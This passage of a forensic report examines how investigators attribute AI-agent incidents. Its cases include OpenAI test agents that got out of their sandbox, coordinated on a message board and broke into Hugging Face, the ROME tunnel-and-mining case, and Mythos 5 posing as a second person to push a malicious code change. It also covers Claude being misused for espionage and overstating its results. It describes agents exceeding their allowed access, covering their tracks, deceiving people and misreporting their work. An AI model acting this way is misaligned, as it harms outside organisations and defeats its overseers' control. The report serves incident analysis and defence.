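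OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It selected about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% to agents in the collection. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%. Most of the activity was outside the collection, which had looked relevant because OpenAI chose it for relevance.

For METR's last visit, OpenAI used a simpler search. It looked for ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the name of the board's storage area followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding these to the earlier collection gave METR about 1,300.

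In the sample described earlier, which dates from this visit and leaves out file transfers, METR found the exact tool call for 93 of 100 messages. For six others it found the agent but not the action, and for one it could not identify the author. (Its detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of the figures must be off by one.) The six include the three that appeared after their authors' transcripts had ended, and two from a single agent whose container reset had erased the part of the transcript in which it wrote them. That agent later reasoned about seeing messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

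METR concludes that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the data contained a bit over 90% of that activity. The figures differ because the data can include an agent but lack part of its work. For example, if an agent posts ten messages but its transcript breaks off after the ninth, METR has the author of all ten messages but the actions behind only nine. The higher figure shows how few participants are missing altogether, but the lower one is a better guide to how much of the agents' conduct an investigator can read.

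Both estimates carry sampling error. Finding the action for 93 of 100 messages gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%, so from this sample alone, the true share could be somewhat below 90%. A sample of 1,000 with the same success rate would narrow the interval to about 91% to 94%. METR separately estimates, from the length of container resets, that the resets erased around 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Since some transcripts also end too early, a total loss of several per cent seems plausible.

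For authorship, 99 correct identifications out of 100 messages give a confidence interval of about 95% to nearly 100%. If the true share were exactly 95%, a random sample of 100 would still yield at least 99 correct identifications about 4% of the time. "Well over 95%" is probably right, but a sample of this size only narrowly supports it.

These intervals assume that every match is correct. An AI agent searched for the matches and was told to try again creatively if it failed, and repeated attempts may produce false matches as well as true ones. METR warns that its analysis agents made errors in other parts of the investigation.

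The percentages also describe messages rather than agents. The board held about 63,000 messages apart from files. If 50 agents were missing from the data and each had posted ten messages, they would account for only 0.8% of the messages, and a sample of 100 would probably include one of theirs or none. Yet any one of those agents could have taken an important step in the attack. An agent that used a different channel and never mentioned the board would not appear in the text search. High coverage of the board also doesn't mean that an investigator could trace 90% of the agents' network connections, because the connections contain no message to search for.

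### Names and signatures

Agents on the board chose their own names, often based on their tasks. METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, but later learned that two agents with the same task had names beginning with it. Three other agents used the number 23619 followed by B, E or F, and METR believes the number stood for a task they shared. Such a name can narrow the search to episodes of one task, but several copies of a task could run at once.

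The investigators were initially unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. They became more confident only when they had enough transcripts to trace nearly any message to its author, which showed that the names were fairly reliable.

Nothing on the board prevented one agent from using another's name. On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had done so by accident, after confusing two names, and had set off an unwanted response. As a remedy, another agent proposed that day that important messages carry a cryptographic signature. An agent signs its messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, which the agent posts under its name. By the end of the day, 19 names had public keys on the board, and METR counted 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the week's total.

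A valid signature shows that the signer held the private key matching the public key, so it links later messages to the one that first posted the public key under that name. But no authority had already tied the name to an episode. An agent could have posted a key under someone else's name and produced equally valid signatures, or passed its private key to another agent, as agents did with notes and stolen credentials. METR also found one agent that acted on a signed message, apparently without verifying the signature.

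To connect a signature to an episode, an investigator has to find the transcript in which the agent created the keys. The public key would be an excellent way to match the two, since a long random value is very unlikely to occur twice by chance. METR found such a transcript for at least one signer. It did not locate the agent calling itself CDA23, which introduced the scheme and signed 90 messages, more than any other agent. CDA23 was absent from the early collection, and the investigators ran out of time to search the larger one.

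## Connecting a victim's logs to another organisation's agents

When agents break into another organisation's systems, the victim has the logs of the break-in and the developer has the transcripts. Nobody compares the two until someone suspects a connection. Hugging Face and OpenAI took a week from the end of the July intrusion to discover that they were investigating the same agents. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's report, except for those of the first and last recorded actions. Those two come from a summary of Hugging Face's timeline that the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

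| Time (UTC) | Event | What the companies understood at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | OpenAI links the scan to ExploitGym |
| July 4–5 | OpenAI's package repository fails under agent activity | OpenAI finds a break-in and rebuilds the server |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | No alert reported |
| July 9, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | No alert reported |
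| July 9, 08:30 | Agents first run code in a Modal customer's sandbox | No alert reported |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first returns internal data | No alert reported |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server | No alert reported |
| July 12 | Agents have administrator access in several Hugging Face clusters | No alert reported |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | Hugging Face detects the intrusion at about this time |
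| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Hugging Face does not know whose agents were responsible |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert | OpenAI sees no connection to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The companies compare findings | Both see that the cases match |

Hugging Face dates the intrusion from July 9 because its reconstruction includes the agents' earlier work in the Modal customer's sandbox, which they used as a base. METR, which worked from transcripts, dates the attack on Hugging Face itself from July 11. An investigator who took July 9 as the start of that attack would begin searching Hugging Face's server logs two days too early.

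### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and that the intruder had moved between internal clusters over a weekend. The alert came from a detection system that uses a language model to sort security telemetry and had correlated several signals. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An earlier signal may therefore have gone unanswered over that weekend.

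Traffic logs alone would have led Hugging Face's investigators back to their own platform. According to the summary Schneier reproduced, the agents' outside base had no direct network path to the company's cluster. The agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run the agents' code. They got the results back through Hugging Face's public interface and by reading other datasets. OpenAI adds that a script on the compromised servers checked one public dataset for new commands every five seconds. In a traffic log, this activity would look like a server reading and writing Hugging Face datasets, which is much of its ordinary work.

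Hugging Face got better evidence from outside its network. While working to stop the intrusion, its responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's sandbox. These logs are the basis of *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline that the company published on July 27. The investigators matched the log entries to shell commands and evaluation submissions, then to records from Hugging Face's own servers and public interface. The second comparison was important because the agents had administrator rights in the sandbox and could have changed its logs.

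The agents had also split up and encrypted many of the commands and files they sent. The investigators deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. They had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands.

The reconstruction contains 17,613 actions, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the timeline. The investigators grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, nine phases and two stages. In the first stage, the agents took control of their outside base, and in the second they broke into Hugging Face. Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, and Hugging Face considers the volume of evidence one of the main ways such agents make a defender's work harder. The true number of actions is probably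 higher, because agents also reached Hugging Face through OpenAI's package repository, and the sandbox's logs would not include that traffic.

On July 16, Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It cited many thousands of actions, a large number of short-lived sandboxes, and a command channel that moved itself between public services. The company also thought the software looked like an agent framework for security research.

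The pace alone is poor evidence of an AI agent. The intruder took 17,613 actions over nearly 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds, which is too fast for one person but slow for an ordinary script. The order of the actions is more informative, because a script follows a fixed plan and an agent adapts to each result. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators described thousands of small decisions rather than one scripted attack. When one route failed, the intruder looked for another. A team of human attackers could have produced a similar pattern, but they would have had to keep it up for four and a half days.

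Hugging Face could not identify the model from the logs. OpenAI was testing its own models without their usual safeguards, but Hugging Face considered only whether an attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without restrictions. If commercial providers had searched their customers' accounts for the attacker, they would probably have found nothing.

The logs also did not show how many agents there were. Hugging Face still wrote of "the agent" in its July 27 summary. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had taken part in the activity against Hugging Face. The agents shared an outside base and stolen credentials, which hid their number much as a gateway hides the sandboxes behind it.

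Investigators who assume there was a single attacker can misread the rest of the evidence. Hugging Face analysed its logs partly to separate real damage from decoy activity, but hundreds of agents were working at once, so some apparent decoys may have been other agents' failed attempts.

### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI's first warning was the network scan of June 27, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The responders who let ExploitGym continue had found that its agents were using the package repository to exchange messages and reach other machines.

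The repository failed late on July 4, and an alert followed the next day. This time the responders found an administrator-level break-in, with an unauthorised account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and brought a rebuilt server online early on July 6. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

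Both alerts came before the Hugging Face intrusion, so they could not have exposed it, but they could have prepared OpenAI to recognise it. The June responders had known about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know of it at the time or see the significance of the agents' communication.

OpenAI reports no further alert until July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, perhaps because outgoing requests from the package repository were routine. It estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and does not say how often the monitoring raises false alarms.

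On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates this contact to July 16. Hugging Face's disclosure contained no account names, hostnames, file fingerprints or exact times, so OpenAI had no specific detail to match against its own records.

Hugging Face had described the attackers well, as autonomous agents that were apparently built on a security research framework and were active over a weekend. OpenAI had been running security tests that weekend, and agents in the same evaluation had already broken into OpenAI's package repository. Searching the test transcripts for commands directed at Hugging Face's internal systems would probably have revealed the connection, but someone had to suspect a connection before they would run that search.

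On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to identity services from accounts associated with the package repository. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs at 17:37, but they still had no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI treats the attacks on its own infrastructure, which set off this alert, as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's servers after July 13, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

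### How the cases met on July 20

The investigators started from the package repository and found that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run had stolen its signing key, using a file stored publicly on an outside platform. OpenAI calls the company behind this platform Organization 1. The file led the investigators to one user's account there, where agents had stored payloads, credentials and server responses between July 9 and 13.

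OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it preserved from the account and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion into its own systems, and that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package repository and the same Organization 1 account. Willison writes more briefly that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. But OpenAI's wording implies that there were more than two, so OpenAI's message may have been the first warning about the others.

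Like the agents' public keys, a credential of this kind is usually too long and random to match by chance. Two organisations can check for a match without revealing the credential by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from it. But a match doesn't show who stole the credential, because anyone who sees it can copy it.

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. If both investigations had found one of those credentials, the match might have meant only that two parties had read the same dataset. A credential from inside Hugging Face's servers would be much stronger evidence of a connection, although agents passed some of these through public datasets too.

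OpenAI describes the two credentials as ones that Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking, but does not identify them. This description matters because Hugging Face was also replacing credentials as a precaution, so a replacement alone would not show that anyone had stolen the credential.

The shared account is weaker evidence than the credentials. Agents found its leaked login details on July 9 in a public archive of pasted text. Other people could have found them too, so the account may have had several users at once. The contents of the files and the times they appeared are better evidence of who used the account than its name is.

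The credentials and the account are also not independent evidence, because OpenAI found the credentials in the account. Suppose somebody else attacked Hugging Face. As invented figures, take a 1% chance that this intruder used the same leaked account and a 1% chance that the stolen credentials reached OpenAI's investigators. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 10,000. But an intruder who used the account might well have left stolen credentials in it. If the chance of that were 90%, the chance of both would be 0.01 × 0.9, or about 1 in 110.

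The hostname doesn't depend on the account. Few outsiders would know the name of a server inside OpenAI's research environment. The hostname's value as evidence depends on where Hugging Face found it, which OpenAI does not specify. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, so the name could have appeared in ordinary traffic. If Hugging Face found it in the commands recovered from the agents' base, it would be strong evidence that the attack came from OpenAI's systems, or at least from someone with access to them.

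OpenAI rightly treats the credentials as showing only that the two incidents might be the same, and the hostname and account as further support. The transcripts could confirm whether they are. Hugging Face had deciphered most of the agents' payloads, and the transcripts should contain the same commands, or the scripts that produced them. If a long command with a random file name appeared in both sets of records, the match would almost certainly not be a coincidence.

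OpenAI's report includes no such pairs. The two companies' accounts agree on the main steps, including the two weaknesses in dataset processing that the agents used. But Hugging Face published its timeline a week after the companies compared findings, and the timeline relies on OpenAI for its description of the escape from the sandbox. The agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent accounts would have been.

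### What outsiders could see

Some of the evidence was public during the intrusion. The security company HiddenLayer spotted two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents were using to pass files. It catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes this material, which includes the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reproduces the description.

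HiddenLayer recorded uploads from 17:01:52 UTC on July 11 to 01:38:36 the next morning. The first upload came 55 minutes after the time OpenAI gives for when agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face's replay also shows a spike in activity on July 11. The three sources agree well for that evening, but the period HiddenLayer recorded covers only about 8% of the intrusion.

The objects are better evidence of what the agents did than of whose agents they were. HiddenLayer names OpenAI's models, but it published after OpenAI had acknowledged its part. Holding stolen data is also weak evidence of theft, since HiddenLayer itself had copies of files that the agents had stolen.

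On September 25, more than two months after the intrusion, a group of researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Using only public information, the paper reports many previously unknown behaviours. Agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face, tried to remove traces of their work, and searched the web for software flaws connected with tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark. Someone who saw these searches in July and recognised the flaws from the benchmark might have guessed that the intruders were taking a test, but not which company had set it.

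Agents had also used Hugging Face in an earlier episode that would have been hard to recognise from Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI reports that on May 26, agents in an unrelated research workload found six Hugging Face users' publicly exposed tokens. They used such tokens to create a private dataset and set up a relay on Hugging Face's application-hosting service. They also requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets.

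These requests would appear in Hugging Face's logs under the names of the users whose tokens the agents had found. Hugging Face might have noticed odd behaviour in those accounts, but it would have needed OpenAI's records to connect that behaviour to an agent. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. One of its internal teams noticed some disallowed internet access around the same time.

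Who holds the logs matters even more for claims that something did not happen. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean, which OpenAI could not have established from its transcripts.

Modal has confirmed that the agents compromised only the customer's sandbox, not its platform. OpenAI reports that its own investigation found no evidence of effects at Organization 1 beyond the one user's account. It does not report that Organization 1 has confirmed this, though Organization 1's logs would be the better place to check.

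## Telling the agent from operators, intruders and faulty infrastructure

When a firewall flags traffic from a machine that runs agents, the cause may be something other than an agent. Ordinary security guidance only partly helps to identify the cause. For an alert about cryptocurrency mining, Alibaba Cloud asks customers to check whether the file behind it is a legitimate business file or one that an attacker ran. For another class of alerts, it asks them to check whether the event was planned maintenance, and to treat it as urgent if not. Neither instruction covers software that a company runs on purpose but that does something nobody planned.

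An investigator of an agent incident needs a longer list of explanations. The table gives seven, each with an observation that it explains much better than the other six do.

| Explanation | What an investigator would expect to find | Why the other explanations would rarely produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tool call | The model wrote the command that caused the traffic, including the destination, and nothing it had read suggested doing so | A package, a scheduled job or a person can act without any such text from the model |
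| A human with access | The process descends from a staff member's login session | An agent's processes normally descend from the service that runs its tool calls |
| An outside intruder | A login from an unknown address came first, or the same files appear on machines that run no agents | An agent's effects usually begin in its own sandbox |
| A malicious package that the agent installed unknowingly | The traffic starts again when someone installs the same version in a clean sandbox with no model | Without a model, no agent can choose the action and no planted text can steer one |
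| Planted text that steered the agent | A file, web page or tool description that the agent read earlier asks for the action or contains its unusual details | An agent acting unprompted would have to arrive at the same details by itself |
| A scheduled job | The process descends from the scheduler, and the traffic recurs at set times even when no episode is running | Most of an agent's activity stops when its sandbox does |
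| A configuration error | The traffic is ordinary, and the alerts began after someone changed a rule or a list of permitted addresses | The other explanations usually involve activity that would look suspicious under any sensible rule |

Activity that appears to come from a scheduler or a staff member may have been caused by an agent or an intruder. An agent can create a scheduled job, and an intruder can log in with a staff member's stolen password. An investigator who finds that the scheduler started a process therefore still has to find out who scheduled it.

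The malicious package is especially easy to mistake for the agent. Suppose `get_data.py`, in the weather program example, had loaded a package that somebody had tampered with, and the package had made the connection. The transcript would contain the same command, and the process log the same Python process. The destination might help tell them apart. The script contains the file server's name, so an address that appears neither there nor in anything the model read or wrote probably came from somewhere else.

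File names are a poor guide to where a file came from. The security software company Elastic has a detection rule, *Suspicious Mining Process Creation Event*, that looks for files known mining programs create, including `aliyun.service`. Aliyun is Alibaba Cloud's Chinese name, so on Alibaba's own servers a hurried engineer could mistake the file for part of the system. In its notes to the rule, Elastic advises checking when the file appeared. An investigator can then compare that time with login sessions and tool calls.

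A quick response can also destroy evidence. Akamai, a network and security company, analysed a mining program that attackers had placed on servers running Ollama, software for hosting language models. Akamai recommends copying the memory of a running process, because the copy may contain keys and a list of the machines the program contacts. Alibaba Cloud's guidance on mining alerts is to terminate the process and, optionally, quarantine the file. That stops the mining, but an engineer who terminates the process before copying its memory loses any evidence held there.

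### Why agreement in time rarely decides

A tool call and a firewall alert will coincide under several of these explanations, as a small calculation with invented figures shows. An investigator starts by giving each of the seven explanations a probability of one in seven. A single episode is running, and it executes tools 30% of the time. The firewall raises alerts on three separate occasions, each during a tool execution.

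These three matches were practically certain if the agent's own command caused the traffic. They were just as certain if a package caused it while the command was running, if planted text led the agent to write the command, or if a badly configured firewall flagged ordinary traffic from the command. If a person, an intruder or a scheduled job caused the traffic independently of the agent, the chance of all three matches was 0.3^3, or 0.027.

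Bayes' theorem multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the observation under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent's own command, the package, the planted text and the configuration error each end at 1/(4 + 3 × 0.027), or about 24.5%. The person, the intruder and the scheduled job share the remaining 2%. Thirty more matches would remove most of that 2% and leave the other four explanations at about 25% each.

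With 200 episodes running in parallel and no match by machine, the timing would be even less useful, and each of the seven explanations would still have a probability of about one in seven.

The calculation also assumes that a malicious package acts immediately. If the package waits an hour, its traffic may not coincide with any of the agent's tool calls, so the lack of a match in time doesn't rule out that one of those calls led to the traffic.

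### The explanations applied to ROME

The published account of the ROME incident counts most clearly against a pure configuration error. A wrong firewall rule can flag harmless traffic or let through traffic it should have blocked, but it can't start a mining program. In the model logs, Alibaba's engineers found tool calls and code that led to the network activity. Even if they misread some of the logs, something on the servers was running software the tasks did not need.

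Faulty controls could still have contributed. According to *Let It Flow*, the sandbox manager applies a separate network policy to each sandbox, and a small proxy enforces it on outgoing traffic. Yet a tunnel to an outside address worked. The engineers do not explain whether the policy allowed the connection, did not apply to that machine, or was bypassed.

A simple scheduled job is also unlikely, because it would recur at regular intervals and the engineers saw no clear pattern in the timing. A maintenance program that starts with certain batches of episodes could look irregular, but the engineers would probably have recognised one of their own programs.

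The most informed doubt about the agent's role came from a commenter on LessWrong. In *sfv's shortform*, sfv had wondered whether the incident was attempted self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control), and the commenter asked why the cause could not be a malicious Python package. The commenter argued that an agent whose commands already run inside Alibaba Cloud gains almost nothing from a tunnel back into it, whereas an outside attacker could use the tunnel to explore the network and look for machines on which to mine cryptocurrency.

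Criminals had done similar things before. Trend Micro's *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking* described two campaigns in 2021 that mined on servers rented from Alibaba Cloud. (Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission.) Akamai's case shows that attackers also target machines that host AI models. Probing an internal network, opening a way back in and then mining would be a natural sequence for such a group, but an odd one for an agent that is supposed to be repairing software.

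A compromised package could also have entered through ROME's training tasks. The team drew material from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and a builder agent worked out which package managers and build tools each task needed. The team preferred popular, well-maintained repositories, but a popular project can still depend on a compromised package.

The team kept about 2,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. If one of them had contained a malicious package, the traffic would have returned whenever the training system drew that task. If each batch had 128 tasks drawn at random, a figure chosen only for illustration, any particular task would turn up in about one batch in 16, at irregular intervals. This would look a lot like the intermittent violations the engineers describe. Grouping the flagged episodes by task would test this explanation. If a package was responsible, the episodes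 should share a task or a dependency, whereas behaviour the model had learned should also appear in tasks with no package in common.

The best reply to the commenter is that the engineers read the logs. They write that the agent itself set up and used the tunnel, and a package that opened its own tunnel would leave no tunnel command in the model's text. Their more general statement, that the agent began the tool calls and code that "led to" the network activity, is weaker evidence because it would also be true of an agent that innocently installed a package. If the engineers described the tunnel accurately, the package explanation is hard to reconcile with it. A package could more easily explain the mining and internal probing, about which the engineers give fewer details.

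Even if the tunnel did not benefit the agent, the agent may still have opened it, because agents write plenty of commands that do them no good. Another commenter in the thread thought the agent had treated the sandbox as an obstacle and tried to bring in more resources from outside, but the paper has too little detail to support this guess about motive. Still, if attackers open such tunnels often and agents very rarely do, finding one should raise the probability that an attacker was responsible. Only a command in the transcript, rather than a summary of one, should bring that probability back down.

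That test cannot rule out planted text, because an agent steered by such text still writes the command itself. The engineers state that the task prompts did not ask for tunnelling or mining, but an agent reads far more than its prompt, and the instruction could have been in a code comment, an error message or a web page. Ezell and colleagues point out that even the description of an innocent-looking tool can contain such an instruction. Alibaba's team knew of these routes and later planted malicious files and hostile tool descriptions in its safety training data. The paper does not report a search for planted instructions in the transcripts linked to the alerts.

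Engineers who read a transcript closely would probably notice a plain request to mine cryptocurrency, which makes it less likely that the agent was following one. They might miss a request that was inside a long file or that the agent had to decode first.

The remaining explanation is a person with legitimate access. An employee who can reach thousands of graphics processors has an obvious reason to mine on them, and commenters in the same LessWrong thread noted that China heavily restricts mining, which would be a reason to disguise it. The tool calls in the logs count against this explanation unless the employee was working through the agent. The timing of processor use would be a further check. Somebody who wanted to mine unnoticed would prefer the quiet periods before each model update, when few episodes are still running. Mining by an agent should begin soon after the relevant tool call,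 however busy the system is.

### The evidence that would exclude a package or a steered agent

The text of the commands would resolve much of this. If the model wrote out the tunnel command and its destination, a package did not open the tunnel. An investigator could then search everything the model had read before that for the same address. If the address appeared in a file from the repository, the agent probably got it there, either by following planted text or by copying an example. If it appeared nowhere, the investigator would still need to find out where the model got it, since a working outside address is hard to guess.

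Knowing where the mining program came from would help establish who was responsible for the mining. The agent might have downloaded it with a command recorded in the transcript. If the file was already in the container before the first tool call, whoever built the container or its packages put it there. The program's contents could also suggest that someone other than the agent was responsible. The samples from the two campaigns Trend Micro described remove "adversaries", apparently rival mining programs, and configure the machine to use a public DNS server. A coding agent has little reason to look for rival miners. It might have downloaded a criminal's script that does so, but then the download should be in the transcript.

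A mining program also needs an account to receive its earnings, so an investigator can check where that account came from. If other victims had already reported the account, that would be strong evidence of a criminal group. If the account's details first appeared in the transcript, when the agent created it, that would be equally strong evidence that the agent was responsible.

Login records would show whether anyone entered the machines before the traffic began. They can't rule out a package or planted text as the cause of the traffic, because neither needs a login.

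As a last check, an investigator can start the same container in a clean environment on an isolated network and replay the recorded commands without a model. If an install command sets off the mining, the package is responsible. Agents rarely behave the same way twice, but this doesn't affect the replay because no model is choosing the commands. The investigator needs the original container and packages, because a package's author may have withdrawn the malicious version. Alibaba's engineers were well placed to do this because the company keeps its container images in a central registry for recreating environments.

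They have not published the command text, the origin of the mining program, any login records or a rerun, though they may have all of these. Based on the public evidence, the agent's own tool calls are still the most likely explanation for the tunnel, mainly because the engineers examined the logs and described the tunnel specifically. A compromised package or planted text could still explain some or all of the other activity.

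### When an error and an agent both contribute

An incident can also need two of these explanations. Ezell and colleagues treat incidents as the result of a chain of causes. The agent's own mistake comes last, but it arises from how developers built the system and the conditions in which it ran. In their example of a prompt injection, somebody planted malicious text on a web page and the developer failed to filter the agent's input. The incident required both, and different people could have prevented each. They also list excessive access to tools as a separate cause.

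In 2026, tests of AI agents produced several mixed cases, in which agents of Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real companies through misconfigured test environments. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in such tests, dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious package that ran on 15 systems.

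In these cases, a configuration error gave the agent access, which it used through its tool calls. A correct configuration would have blocked the same commands at the edge of the test environment. If the agent had not sent those commands, the open route would have gone unused, and perhaps unnoticed.

The infrastructure fault and the agent's contribution need separate evidence. An investigator can confirm the fault by starting an identical sandbox without an agent and making a harmless connection to an outside address. If the connection succeeds, the route was open regardless of what any agent did. The investigator can then assess the agent's contribution by comparing episodes that had the same access. Suppose 1,000 episodes ran in the faulty environment and 20 of them attacked a real company. All 1,000 had the open route, so it can't explain why only those 20 attacked. The difference must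 come from the tasks, chance variation in the model's output, or something that only those 20 agents had read.

The transcripts should also show whether an agent used an open route or got past a control. An agent that meets no barrier will usually connect at the first attempt. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents had to find ways to make the package repository fetch things it was not meant to fetch. Calling both a misconfiguration would hide whether the control was missing or the agents defeated it.

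Willison quotes a description of another case from 2026, a test in which Mythos 5 had to solve a cyber challenge and chose to do it by corrupting software that others depend on. It created an account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept a malicious change. It then created a second account to pose as another person and endorse the change. It also sent targeted emails with malicious content. Internet access explains how the messages could reach a real maintainer, but not why Mythos 5 posed as a second person to support its own change.

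The maintainer would have seen what looked like two people agreeing with each other. GitHub's logs might have linked the accounts by address, but only the test's own records could show that one agent was running both. According to the same source, the agent also planned a prompt injection against other coding agents. If the injection had succeeded, anyone investigating those agents would have found the planted text and might well have blamed a human attacker, when it had been written by an agent in another organisation's test.

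### Dividing the work between operators and a model

In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, human operators directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it with high confidence to the Chinese state (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The operators told the model that it worked for a legitimate security company and was carrying out defensive tests, and they broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

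Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from surveying a network to attacking it and to make the final decisions about which data to take.

Anthropic was in a good position to judge this because the operators were using its service, so it could examine what they sent and what the model returned. The published evidence is more limited, and consists mostly of a description of the attack's phases and what the people and the model did in each. Anthropic also cites the speed of the requests, which no human could have matched. The first version of its summary gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

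Speed shows that software sent the requests, but not who decided what they should contain. The operators had built a program around Claude that passed it tasks and collected the results. A message this program sent automatically might repeat an instruction a person had written days earlier. As with Hugging Face's logs, requests that adapted to the previous result would be better evidence of how much the model decided.

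The estimate also depends on what one counts. Suppose people make five decisions about whether to proceed with a campaign, while the model makes 45 decisions about what to try next and issues 4,950 commands. The model did 99.9% of the work if every step counts and 90% if only decisions count, yet people made every decision about whether to proceed. Anthropic does not publish a count or a rule for counting, so outsiders can't reproduce its estimate of 80% to 90%. The figure is best read as an informed impression of how much of the work the model did. It doesn't measure control of the campaign, which Anthropic itself attributes to the operators.

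The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are the addresses, file fingerprints and similar details that other organisations can use to search their own logs. Anthropic may have had reasons to withhold them, such as protecting the victims or a continuing investigation. But without them, outsiders could not match the campaign to a known intrusion and check Anthropic's account against a victim's records.

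Such a check would have been useful because Claude's accounts of its own work were unreliable. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings, at times claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to verify its results, and they could do much of this on their own machines, where Anthropic could not see it. A tally based on Anthropic's records would omit that work and overstate the model's share.

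## How complete and trustworthy the records are

In the weather program example, the investigator found the right episode because its transcript still contained the command. Several problems could have prevented this. If the sandbox had restarted and wiped the last ten minutes of the transcript, the record would have been incomplete. If the agent had replaced the command's output with a harmless message, the record would have lacked integrity, meaning that it existed but was false. If the operator had handed over only transcripts containing the file server's numerical address, this selection would have excluded the episode, because the script didn't print the address.

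An investigator who finds nothing may not know whether the transcripts were poorly selected or the command was never recorded. A larger set of transcripts can correct a poor selection, but it can't restore a command that no transcript contains. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best case for studying these problems because METR describes the limits of its own evidence at length.

### Records that did not survive

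METR's investigation covers June 26 to July 13, but nearly all its evidence dates from July 7 or later. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the package repository that agents had been using as a message board, and it told the investigators that this erased every message there. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement, from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access. For the ten days between that agent gaining access and the replacement, they had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

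The old messages may still exist in the storage that OpenAI preserved from the old server. OpenAI says the agents that set up the July board had been trained while an earlier board was in use, so reading the old messages might show which of those agents' habits were new.

Container resets removed evidence in smaller pieces. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped the recent part of its transcript, but any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. METR first estimated a loss of 7.5%, then judged that too high and lowered it to 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the reduction, so readers can't check them.

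The average also doesn't show when the losses happened. Resets came in waves, one late on July 9 and two larger ones around the night of July 10 to 11, just before agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. In an invented example, agents are equally active for 120 hours and lose 4% of that time, or 4.8 hours' worth. If half the loss falls within one six-hour period, 40% of the activity in that period is missing. The records from the hours before the break-in therefore probably have more gaps than the overall figure suggests.

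Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR suspects that some outside process ended the runs, but it did not examine the ends of these transcripts to confirm this, and some of the endings are missing. METR therefore doesn't know what these agents would have submitted as their answers.

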